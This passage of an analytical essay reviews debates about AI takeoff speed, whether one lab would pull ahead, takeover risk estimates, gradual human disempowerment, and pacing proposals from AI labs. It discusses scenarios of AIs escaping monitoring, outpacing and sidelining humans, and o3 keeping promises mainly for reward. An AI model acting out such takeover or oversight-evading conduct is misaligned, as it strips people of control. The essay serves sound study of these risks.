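A commenter on Hanson's post raised a more serious problem. Even if every insight is small, an AI might produce them ten or a hundred times as fast as the best human researcher. Suppose 10,000 researchers each have one insight a week. An AI that has 100 a week adds only 1% to the total, as Hanson would expect. But if its owner can run 1,000 copies, and the copies don't keep finding the same insights, they produce ten times as many as all the human researchers. The size of each improvement then matters less than how many copies each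 laboratory can run.

Hanson told AI Impacts that he would change his mind if he saw an example of one innovation that greatly improved a system's performance, or evidence of an important architectural difference between human brains and those of other primates. He accepted that AlphaGo was a jump, but thought it no bigger than others in the previous 70 years of computing. He also said that human-level AI was probably at least a century away. That estimate now looks much too long, but he could still be right about how many laboratories would reach human-level AI together.

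### Know-how that nobody has written down

Vinding denies that any single thing called intelligence explains human power, and thinks machines have long been improving machines. *When Machines Improve Machines* borrows an example from the software engineer Ramez Naam. Intel, the chip company, uses computers to design its chips, so better chips give it better computers for designing the next ones. Yet Intel did not pull far ahead of the world economy, and its growth slowed as it got larger.

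Yudkowsky has a good answer to the Intel example. Intel's engineers could improve their computers, but they could not use the profits to give themselves bigger or faster brains. An AI that works on its own design does not have this limit.

Vinding's other point is harder to answer. He argues that even with a million times as many software designers, progress would soon depend on something else, such as making chips or generating power. Suppose designing a new AI takes half the development time and building its hardware takes the other half. Making design 1,000 times as fast would cut the total time by only about half. To progress much faster, an AI would have to speed up large parts of the economy, which nearly everyone is already trying to do.

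Much of that economy also depends on tacit knowledge, such as how to work the controls of an oil rig or read a stranger's face. In the 2017 blog post *Disjunctive AI scenarios*, Sotala quotes Vinding's claim that people can learn most of this knowledge only through repeated trial and error. An AI that wanted the economy to grow would therefore do better to cooperate with people than to attack them.

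Kaj Sotala, who writes about AI risk, found this argument compelling but thought progress in AI had already weakened it. Tacit knowledge is largely pattern recognition, which AI was getting good at. Computers could already recognize faces better than people. A DeepMind program had improved power efficiency in Google's data centres by 15%, although engineers had already tuned them carefully. If such a program lacks information, the company can install more sensors. Sotala expected firms to reorganize around AI in this way until much of the old know-how was obsolete.

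His reply works best for jobs that leave a record. A data centre produces measurements every second, but an experienced rig worker may notice a strange vibration that no instrument records. A company could add a vibration sensor, but only after someone realizes that the vibration matters.

Sotala also discusses AI researcher J. Storrs Hall's argument that a self-improving AI would do best to specialize and buy everything else from an economy that was improving too. This makes a lone takeover less likely. But Hall expected networks of AIs to grow very quickly, in one scenario from the equivalent of 30,000 people to about 5 billion in a decade, doubling roughly every seven months. If those AIs thought 1,000 times as fast as humans, an hour spent waiting for a person would feel like six weeks. They would soon prefer to deal with each other, except when they needed something physical.

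Sotala concludes that AIs might trade with people at first and later collectively outpace them. Vinding's argument is therefore a fairly good reason to doubt that one AI will take over, but a much weaker reason to think humans will keep their position.

### Thinking that pays for better thinking

The mathematician I. J. Good proposed the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treats it as a question about investment, asking how much extra thinking an AI gets back from the work it puts into improving its own thinking.

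Yudkowsky starts with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. The growth was this slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons appeared after a delay. If the other neutrons alone had led to 1.0006 new ones each, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. The physicist Enrico Fermi stayed safe because he understood the atoms well enough to calculate what would happen, and didn't just extend the line on his graph. Yudkowsky says that nobody understands thinking well enough to do the same for AI.

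He describes three possible results. The returns might shrink so quickly that self-improvement stalls. They might be about as good as the returns on human investment, in which case the economy would speed up but no single AI would contribute much of the progress. He attributes roughly this view to Hanson, who has predicted a world economy that doubles in between a month and a year. Or the returns might be so large and quick that an AI could rewrite its software, get more computers and become far more capable before anyone built another chip factory.

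Yudkowsky expects large returns, partly because of human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the earlier step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains don't seem to have become drastically harder to produce. He calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". Engineers may also struggle to make improvements that evolved easily. His stronger reason is that farming, science and computers all made later progress easier, but none let people enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. Human history therefore can't show what happens when a mind can make such changes to itself.

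A simple formula makes the possibilities clearer:

dI/dt = cI^k

Here I is ability, t is time in years, c sets the speed of growth, and k describes how strongly present ability helps to produce more. If k is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls as ability rises. If k is exactly 1, ability grows by the same percentage every year, like money at compound interest. If k is above 1, the growth rate rises as ability rises. In the table, I starts at 1 and c is 0.1 a year.

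| Ability after | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 15 years | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 19 years | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 20 years | 4 | 7.4 | Infinite |

With k = 1.5, the formula reaches infinity at year 20, so it must fail before then, as the AI runs short of chips, power or time for experiments. Someone who watched only the first ten years could easily underestimate the later growth, because all three curves start at the same speed and after a decade the fastest is less than twice as high as the slowest.

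### Would the leader pull away?

Fast growth alone doesn't put one system ahead of its rivals. Suppose two laboratories follow the same curve, one six months behind the other, and learn nothing from each other. With k = 1, the leader is always about 5% more capable. If both then started growing ten times as fast, the leader would still be 5% ahead. With k = 0.5, the lead shrinks to about 2.5% after 20 years. With k = 1.5, it grows to 10% after ten years, and after 19 years the leader is more than twice as capable.

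Real laboratories do learn from each other. Yudkowsky argues that the country with the most knowledge doesn't move further and further ahead because knowledge spreads across borders. When he was writing, China's economy was growing by about 8% a year and Australia's by about 3%, because China could easily adopt what others had worked out. Chimpanzees, by contrast, never caught up with early humans, because human genes did not spread to them.

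Hanson gave almost the same explanation in 2011, when he said chimpanzees could not copy humans well enough to gain from human culture. So both men think a leader pulls away when the others can't copy it. They disagree about whether a leading AI's rivals would be in China's position or the chimpanzees'.

Yudkowsky lists conditions that would favour a single winner. Only a few projects would lead, and they would keep their research secret. Their AIs would be too different to exchange what they had learned. One project would find a basic improvement that the others lacked, and its AI could use ever more hardware without splitting into parts with separate goals. Progress would speed up sharply near the end, so a seven-day lead would be enough to stop every competitor. If there were many similar AIs, and their owners earned more by selling discoveries than by hiding them, the AIs would advance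 together.

He presents these as two extremes, and the conditions need not occur together. Enormous returns could produce a single winner even if most of the other conditions favoured a group. For example, if a simple trick turned an AI into a superintelligence within five seconds, rivals would be unlikely to find it in that time. He doesn't consider this example plausible, but it shows why the likely size of the returns matters so much to him.

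### Below 1% or near 50%

In a 2024 debate, Hanson put the chance below 1% that AI destroys humanity or permanently takes away its power, while Shapira put it near 50%.

Hanson reached his figure by listing assumptions that would all have to be true. For example, a system must improve enormously and quickly, its goals must conflict with human values, and people must fail to notice it and shut it down in time. If seven independent assumptions each have a 50% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is about 0.8%.

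Shapira objected that the seven assumptions aren't independent. For example, a system that has become far cleverer than its owners and wants something they would hate is also likely to get past their monitoring. If the first two assumptions have a 50% chance each, and each of the other five has a 90% chance once the earlier ones hold, the total is about 15%. Shapira's objection therefore seriously weakens an estimate below 1%, but it doesn't justify an estimate of 50% unless a rapid rise and bad goals already seem quite likely.

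Hanson and Shapira also disagreed about how much warning people would get. Hanson tracks how quickly machines take over paid jobs, and expects that trend to show when there is reason to worry. Shapira compared people who wait for such a trend to tigers watching the Industrial Revolution, who had no chance of evolving a defence by the time factories appeared. Humans can react much faster than tigers, since a government can pass a law within months. But the automation figures may also rise late, because firms take time to adopt a system after it can do the work.

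Shapira also had a good reply to Hanson's emphasis on spreading innovations. One part of a large AI could share a discovery with the other parts in less than a millisecond, so the slow spread that limits a civilization might hardly limit a single machine, though the machine would still have to make the discoveries.

### The pace of progress in late 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by time horizon. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the horizon on largely software tasks doubles about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

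AI models did worse on work that required judgment. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning needs results that can be checked quickly, so it is hard to apply to choices such as what to study next. An AI that writes excellent code but chooses poor research projects will still depend on people for a large part of AI research.

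A steadily doubling horizon isn't enough to determine k, because the result depends on the scale. The doubling looks like k = 1, but the same progress would be a straight line on a scale that adds a point for every doubling. A better clue is whether AI is speeding up AI research.

METR assessed the acceleration of AI R&D at Anthropic in October 2026. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent a further speed-up. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence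 METR had found most informative, much of which had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders can't check how well the evidence supports the conclusions.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks the METR report strongly supports the conclusion that AI will soon be able to do all AI research. He treats it as a separate question whether progress would then keep accelerating even without more computing power, which corresponds roughly to k above 1. That requires three things: better AI must supply much more research labour, the extra labour must produce results without running out of computing power for experiments, and those results must lead to much better AI. Davidson became much more confident about the first but only slightly more confident about the second. A doubling of speed without a serious shortage of computing power rules out the most pessimistic views about bottlenecks,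 but a shortage could still come later. He considers an intelligence explosion far from inevitable.

In the same month, however, Google reported in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that AI had automated some parts of the company's AI research but had not significantly sped up the process from start to finish. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

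On 29 November, however, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. The systems help to design architectures, choose settings, generate training data and find bugs (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). Google had released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks. Kavukcuoglu did not say that the process could run by itself, and he said humans would continue to oversee it. He also credited recursive self-improvement for the laboratory's stronger position among its competitors (Faridi, 2026, *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*).

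The October report and the November interview are hard to reconcile fully, because Argon was the first of those four models. AI may have saved time on many tasks while the slowest steps, such as large training runs, took as long as before. There were also incentives to give each account, since a safety report is more reassuring if it shows no acceleration, and a company looks more impressive if its AI helps build the next one.

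### How close are the rivals?

If Anthropic really had doubled its speed while Google's stayed the same, it would pull ahead of Google each year by a year's worth of progress at the old pace. The published models show no such gap yet. Google's Argon matched OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on key benchmarks, according to IBTimes UK's *Gemini 4 Argon Matches GPT-6 Astra on Key Benchmarks* (2026). The Stochastic Parrot's *Argon's Post Never Says Astra, Opus or Fable in Text* (2026) found that, of the 19 tests in Google's own comparison with its rivals, Argon came first on 13, tied on one and was behind on five. On an independent index it led by only 1.9 points, and Google had left the second-place model off its chart.

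The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come from Chinese companies and are some months behind the leading models. At METR's rate of doubling, a model six months behind has a time horizon about a third as long. That is a large difference for someone who needs a week's work done, but much smaller than the gap between humans and chimpanzees. The short lag also shows that rivals can follow the leaders fairly quickly, which supports Hanson's account of how gains spread.

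Published models are an imperfect guide, because the leading laboratories have stronger unreleased ones. Google at first gave Argon only to selected partners and people working on computer security. If one laboratory used a much better model privately to do research, its lead could grow for months before any public test showed it.

Secrecy, one of Yudkowsky's conditions for a single winner, is becoming more common. Anthropic described its cuts to the METR report as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." This gives some support to both men, because Anthropic thinks its rivals could use what it knows, as Hanson would expect, and is trying to keep that information from them. There are also few leading projects. But so far nobody has seen a basic improvement that one laboratory has and the others cannot match.

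Having several equally capable AIs helps people correct mistakes only if the AIs make different mistakes, and similar training may lead them to make the same ones. If every hospital consulted a different AI, but all the AIs had learned the same wrong dose, comparing the hospitals would not reveal the error.

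## What should be protected in the transition to AI?

If every hospital's AI recommends the same wrong dose, doctors can correct it as long as someone notices the error and the doctors still have both the skill and the authority to change it. A society could lose either of these without the other, and if it lost the authority, the skill might survive in machines. People who disagree about where the value of the future lies will also disagree about which loss is worse.

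### Collapse and takeover

Suppose a war destroys the power grid, the universities and most hospitals. The survivors have lost much of their accumulated culture, but they have the same brains as before and still run their own affairs.

AIs could instead take over and preserve all of human culture. They might keep every medical textbook, cure more patients than doctors did and write new songs in old languages, but people would have no say in any of it. Or AIs might preserve neither culture nor human control, like the paperclip maximizer, which would melt down hospital scanners to make paperclips.

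Almost everyone would rank the paperclip maximizer last. Someone who values existing culture for its own sake, as Cohen did, has a reason to prefer AIs that look after the libraries to a war that burns them. If people governing themselves matters most to you, you have a reason to prefer the collapse, at least if it kills few people. Yudkowsky would first ask what the AIs are trying to achieve, because he thinks AIs with perfect libraries could still fill the universe with something worthless.

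People may also recover from a collapse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats the loss of civilization as existential only if it permanently destroys or drastically reduces humanity's long-term potential. Survivors could recover without recreating today's institutions and machines. On this account, anyone who predicts a permanent loss has to explain why survivors could never reorganize and rebuild.

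### Could people rebuild?

Past disasters give some grounds for optimism about whether culture can survive or recover. After the palaces of Bronze Age Greece fell around 1200 BC, Greeks stopped writing for roughly four centuries, then adapted an alphabet from the Phoenicians. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people within a few years, but the survivors kept their crafts, laws and universities. But the Greeks could borrow an alphabet only because other people still had one. No collapse so far has struck the whole world at once, so these cases are a weak guide to what would happen in a global collapse.

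*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) models recovery from a collapse using the fraction of knowledge, technology and resources that survives and the time people take to rebuild. It argues that people can improve both in advance, for example by storing "recovery kits" of essential knowledge about farming, medicine, materials and power. The Svalbard Global Seed Vault already holds more than a million seed samples. But the model takes both values as inputs, so it can't establish how likely a real society would be to recover.

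Henrich's formula for copied skills suggests why such kits might matter. For a hypothetical skill so hard that α/β is 15, a population would need about 1.8 million learners to keep improving it. If good instructions reduced the usual copying loss, α, by 2β, about 250,000 learners would be enough. Ten million survivors scattered in isolated towns of a few thousand might lose the skill even with the instructions.

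The formula is too pessimistic in one respect, because survivors would know many things that took their ancestors centuries to discover. Anyone who remembers that washing hands prevents infection knows something that almost no doctor knew in 1800. On the other hand, miners have already removed much of the easily reached coal and ore, although ruined cities would contain plenty of refined metal.

For anyone who counts only total value, the chance of recovering from a dark age matters far more than the speed of recovery, though people living through it would care more about how long it lasted. If humanity would otherwise last another million years, a dark age of 1,000 years would take up 0.1% of that time. A one-in-ten chance of never recovering would reduce the expected length of humanity's future by about 10%, a hundred times as much.

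### Going ahead or waiting

Similar arithmetic helps explain why people who agree about the danger of AI can disagree about what to do. The numbers in this illustration are invented. Let p be the chance that AI successors take over if developers go ahead now. Let h be the retained share, the fraction of what matters that would survive a takeover. Let d be the share of the future's value that would be lost by delay. Assume that delay removes the takeover risk completely.

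Give a future with no takeover and no delay a value of 1. Going ahead produces this future with probability 1 − p, and a future worth h with probability p. Its expected value is

(1 − p) + ph = 1 − p(1 − h)

Delay produces 1 − d for certain. Going ahead is therefore better when

d > p(1 − h)

Two people might agree that the chance of an AI takeover, p, is 0.5 and the loss from delay, d, is 0.1. If one of them thinks AIs would carry on 90% of what matters, going ahead has an expected loss of 0.05, half the loss from delay. If the other thinks AIs would carry on nothing that matters, the expected loss is 0.5, five times the loss from delay. They should therefore choose different policies.

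| p | h | Expected loss from going ahead | Loss from delay | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.1 | Go ahead |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.275 | 0.1 | Delay |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | Delay |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Equal |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | Go ahead |

Someone who gives even odds to h = 0.9 and h = 0 should delay, because their average h is 0.45. But someone who is sure that h is 0.9 should never prefer a delay that loses this much, even if a takeover is certain.

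This is fairly close to the real dispute. Hanson puts the chance of an AI catastrophe below 1%, which would favour going ahead whatever h is. But he also expects artificial life to rule the earth eventually, so over a long enough period his p is high too. He can be relaxed about that only if he thinks h is fairly high or that delay would not prevent the change. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about h mainly because they disagree about how much human value AIs would inherit.

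The loss from delay is just as debatable. If humanity could last a million years and each year were equally valuable, waiting ten years would lose only 0.00001 of the total value. Even with h at 0.9, delay would then be better whenever the chance of a takeover was above one in 10,000. For the loss to be around 0.1, delay would have to do lasting damage, for example by letting a dictatorship build powerful AI first.

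Delay might also leave most of the risk in place. If p is 0.5 and h is 0, but waiting removes only a tenth of the risk, the gain from waiting is 0.05 and the loss is 0.1. The retained share could be negative if successors created enough suffering to outweigh everything good they kept.

The illustration also leaves out the claims of people now alive. About 60 million people die every year, and AI might help to save some of them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that argues for slowing down, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But a takeover could be far worse for living people than any delay. If AIs killed all eight billion of them and then carried on 90% of what matters, the loss by the formula would be a tenth of the future's value. Most people would say that the victims had a right not to be killed,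 however valuable the culture the AIs went on to create.

### Cultural drift

Waiting would do more harm if human civilization were already in decline, and Hanson thinks it is. In *AI is Acceleration*, he argues that until a few centuries ago most cultures were well adapted to surviving. There were many of them, they changed slowly, and harsh conditions eliminated those with bad habits. The world now has fewer distinct cultures and less famine and war. Competition still eliminates badly run firms, but it puts little pressure on how people marry, raise children or govern themselves. Hanson calls the result cultural drift, in which weaker selection among cultures lets norms change in ways that make a culture less likely to survive.

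Hanson's main evidence is the fall in birth rates. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a forum post about a talk he gave in 2024, quotes him as expecting several centuries of declining population with very little innovation. Groups such as the Amish, whose numbers he says double every 20 years, would eventually dominate. There are about 400,000 Amish, so 14 doublings would bring them to about 6.6 billion in 280 years. Much could change in that time, and one reader suggested that liberal groups might split off from the Amish as they grew. Hanson considers this future pretty bad but does not expect humanity to go extinct.

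The post raises the question of why drift is a problem for humanity, since selection is working normally if the Amish replace a culture that has few children. Hanson replied that people value things about their culture that very different cultures would discard. Likewise, he said, Romans who liked Roman culture should have wanted to prevent its fall. That is a good reason to worry, but it depends on what people value as well as on what survives, so a remedy that preserved none of what they value would not help them.

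In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, Hanson proposes such a remedy. He thinks most people strongly oppose giving markets much more control over human life, but seem more willing to let markets shape AIs. AIs with bad habits would earn less, so their owners would run fewer copies of them, and AI culture would become adaptive again. He thinks this could fail if people loved AIs so much that they protected them from the market, or feared them so much that they passed laws tying AIs to human culture.

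One reader objected that the obvious adaptation for an AI culture would be to cut humans out. An AI spreads in a market by making money for its owner, and may do nothing for anyone else. The reader also noted that rich capitalist countries have unusually low birth rates. Hanson himself says capitalism caused the rapid change that other parts of culture failed to keep up with, so it is odd to expect more capitalism to restore what people miss.

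In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi describes how competition can lead to a world that almost nobody would have chosen. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but farming supported more people on the same land, so farmers tended to win fights over territory. Competition among digital minds might similarly favour those that worked harder or feared failure more. In an extreme case that Assadi takes from Bostrom, they might stop being conscious because consciousness didn't help them make money.

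Assadi thinks a world government, strong cooperation between rival powers, or weapons that greatly favoured defenders could each prevent this, and argues that anyone who dismisses the danger must be very confident that at least one of them will exist. Suppose there is an even chance that no world government forms, an even chance that cooperation then fails too, and an even chance that defenders then have no great advantage. With these invented numbers, the chance that all three are missing is still one in eight.

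Assadi leaves open whether a future that nobody chose would be bad. Hanson could reply that competition also produced most of what people now value. But that competition acted on human beings, whose biology kept joy and friendship in each new way of life. Nothing guarantees that competition among AIs would preserve them. In experiments, OpenAI's o3 kept promises mainly when it expected a reward, which is a reason to be wary of selecting minds for whatever succeeds in competition.

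### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control even if no AI rebelled and no laboratory pulled ahead of the others. Institutions serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need people to function. About 60% of American national income has gone to labour for more than a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of the economy. Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, which most of them earn by doing work that somebody needs.

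A government has practical reasons to fund hospitals, because healthy workers pay taxes and healthy soldiers defend the country. If AI companies paid nearly all the taxes and machines did the fighting, the government could let the hospitals decay without becoming poorer or weaker. Citizens might still have the vote, but they would have lost the power they had when the government needed their taxes and military service.

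Competition would create the pressure to replace people. A firm that insisted on human approval for every decision would lose business to a faster rival. People would then stop training for jobs they expected AI to take, which would make AI even more necessary. Firms could also spend their growing profits on persuading voters and politicians to allow more automation. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a mild outcome, in which people stay rich but control a shrinking share of the world, from an extreme one, in which they cannot afford land, energy or food because AIs can use them more profitably.

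They are also doubtful about the kind of selection Hanson hopes for. So far, harmful ideologies have been limited because a culture that destroyed its members lost the people who spread it. If AIs can spread ideas among themselves, an ideology could ruin human lives and keep spreading. On this view, competition among AIs might end drift in AI culture but worsen it in human culture.

Countries that depend on oil revenue are a partial test of the argument. Saudi Arabia does not tax its citizens' wages, and it holds no national elections. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in the 1960s, and it has remained one. A government that needs its citizens' taxes less can therefore still serve them, at least if they had firm control of it beforehand. Both countries still need people as doctors, engineers and soldiers, though, so neither comes close to fully replacing human labor.

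Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down. He thinks people will notice what is happening and fight back, and that this conflict, as well as the technology itself, may cause some of the greatest upheaval. There are already signs of resistance. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, cites a survey in which 57% of Americans opposed building a data centre in their community.

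Jedlička is right that people rarely watch passively as they lose their livelihoods. But Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, and they argue that economic power can be used to overcome it. AI may also take away the bargaining power that resistance depends on. A strike works only while employers need the strikers, so people who want to resist have more power now than they would after most jobs had gone.

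### Freedom, a halt or a speed limit

Hanson would leave AIs largely free to develop their own culture. He says descendants have always changed their values and eventually become strong enough to win conflicts with their ancestors, and that preventing this with AI would require "unprecedented powers over descendants." But AI developers already have such powers, which no parent has. They can't train a model without influencing what it tends to do, so they can only choose how carefully to use that influence.

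Hanson does see a practical danger for workers. If AIs can do nearly every job, wages should fall to what it costs to run an AI, far too little for a human to live on. He therefore recommends that people insure themselves against suddenly losing their jobs. Insurance could protect them well as long as courts still enforced the policies. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, that protection could fail once people had little economic power left.

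In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares call for an international agreement to stop anyone from building more capable AI, with close monitoring of the computer chips needed to build it. They think an AI takeover is likely and would leave almost nothing of value, so they consider a delay worthwhile even if it requires great sacrifices. The plan is weakest on enforcement, because if only the most careful countries obeyed the ban, a less careful one could build the AI instead.

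Amodei rejects a halt partly for this reason. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he thinks people can build it safely. His essay, published on 30 November, proposes laws for companies at or near the frontier instead. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, lists its five parts:

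- Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally.
- The government or licensed testers would examine models and could block both their release and their training.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the laboratories with the same access as employees, much as supervisors do in banks.
- Companies would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.
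- Companies could not train or deploy models above certain levels of ability unless safety and security had improved to match.

Amodei suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. For now, Anthropic will wait only 14 days, during which it can use the new model for safety work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the shorter wait partly to investor pressure. Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) reports that Amodei calls this delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

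In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Olle Häggström (2026) compares AI developers to someone driving through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He thinks the driver should stop, and that Amodei is barely braking. If six more generations of models lead to an AI that nobody can control, waiting 14 days for each generation will delay that AI by only 84 days. Häggström thinks a company that may be about to destroy the world should stop even if its competitors don't.

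By the same arithmetic, Amodei's proposed law would gain 360 to 540 days. That is still not long, but the calculation leaves out the power to block a dangerous model, which could matter much more than the waiting period. The 14-day wait is harder to defend. At the rate of progress METR has measured, time horizons advance by only about an eighth of a doubling in 14 days. Anthropic might find an obvious fault in that time, but would have little chance to study a subtle one.

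In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that states should stay free to pass stricter laws and that companies should remain liable for harm they carelessly cause. But he considers Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate. Amodei hopes that a leading company can draw others into a "race to the top" on safety. Mowshowitz replies that a company that stays in the lead also draws others into a faster race to superintelligence.

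On the same day, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, want laboratories to agree on these limits and to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability. By itself, a limit on the speed of AI development only postpones the day when AIs are as far above humans as humans are above chimpanzees. A limit on the capability gap could prevent that, but someone would have to measure the gap and persuade every laboratory to respect it.

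### Should people hand decisions to AI?

Five days before these proposals appeared, a report in Axios started a public argument about whether people should want to keep control. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. They reason from examples like driverless cars. If a machine makes fewer fatal mistakes than people do, refusing to let it drive means more people die. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Altman called the idea of a gradual handover "terrible".

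Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, but Axios stood by its report. According to Castro, Amodei distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and that efficiency never justified giving up self-determination. He also accused unnamed rivals of praising human control without changing what they build.

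The distinction is sound, but many tasks include decisions about how people should treat each other. Calculating a dose is a technical job, but an AI that sets a triage rule also decides who ought to wait. AIs would come very close to governing in a possible future economy that Amodei himself has described, where they distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, perhaps using principles derived from human values.

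Society could also hand over control without deciding to. Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI, says the AI industry has a "silent consensus" that machines will replace humans as the main force in society. He told a Harvard audience that people share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). Ruxandra Teslo's *Handing over humanity* (2026) describes an AI developer who expected a benevolent AI to rule everyone. He did not prefer this outcome, but he feared that otherwise everyone would die.

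People who think a handover is inevitable have little reason to prepare for taking decisions back. Suppose hospitals let AIs do all the diagnosis because they make fewer errors than doctors. Students stop learning to diagnose, the number of human learners falls below the threshold in Henrich's formula, and the skill declines in people, though AIs still have it. A generation later, voters might still have the legal right to put doctors back in charge, but there might be no doctors able to do the job.

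Hospitals could prevent this by paying some doctors to keep practising. The US Naval Academy did something similar in 2015, when it went back to teaching navigation by the stars in case satellite navigation failed. But a navy does not have to make a profit. A hospital that paid for a skill it hoped never to need would cost more to run than one that didn't, so it would probably need a law or public money to keep its doctors.
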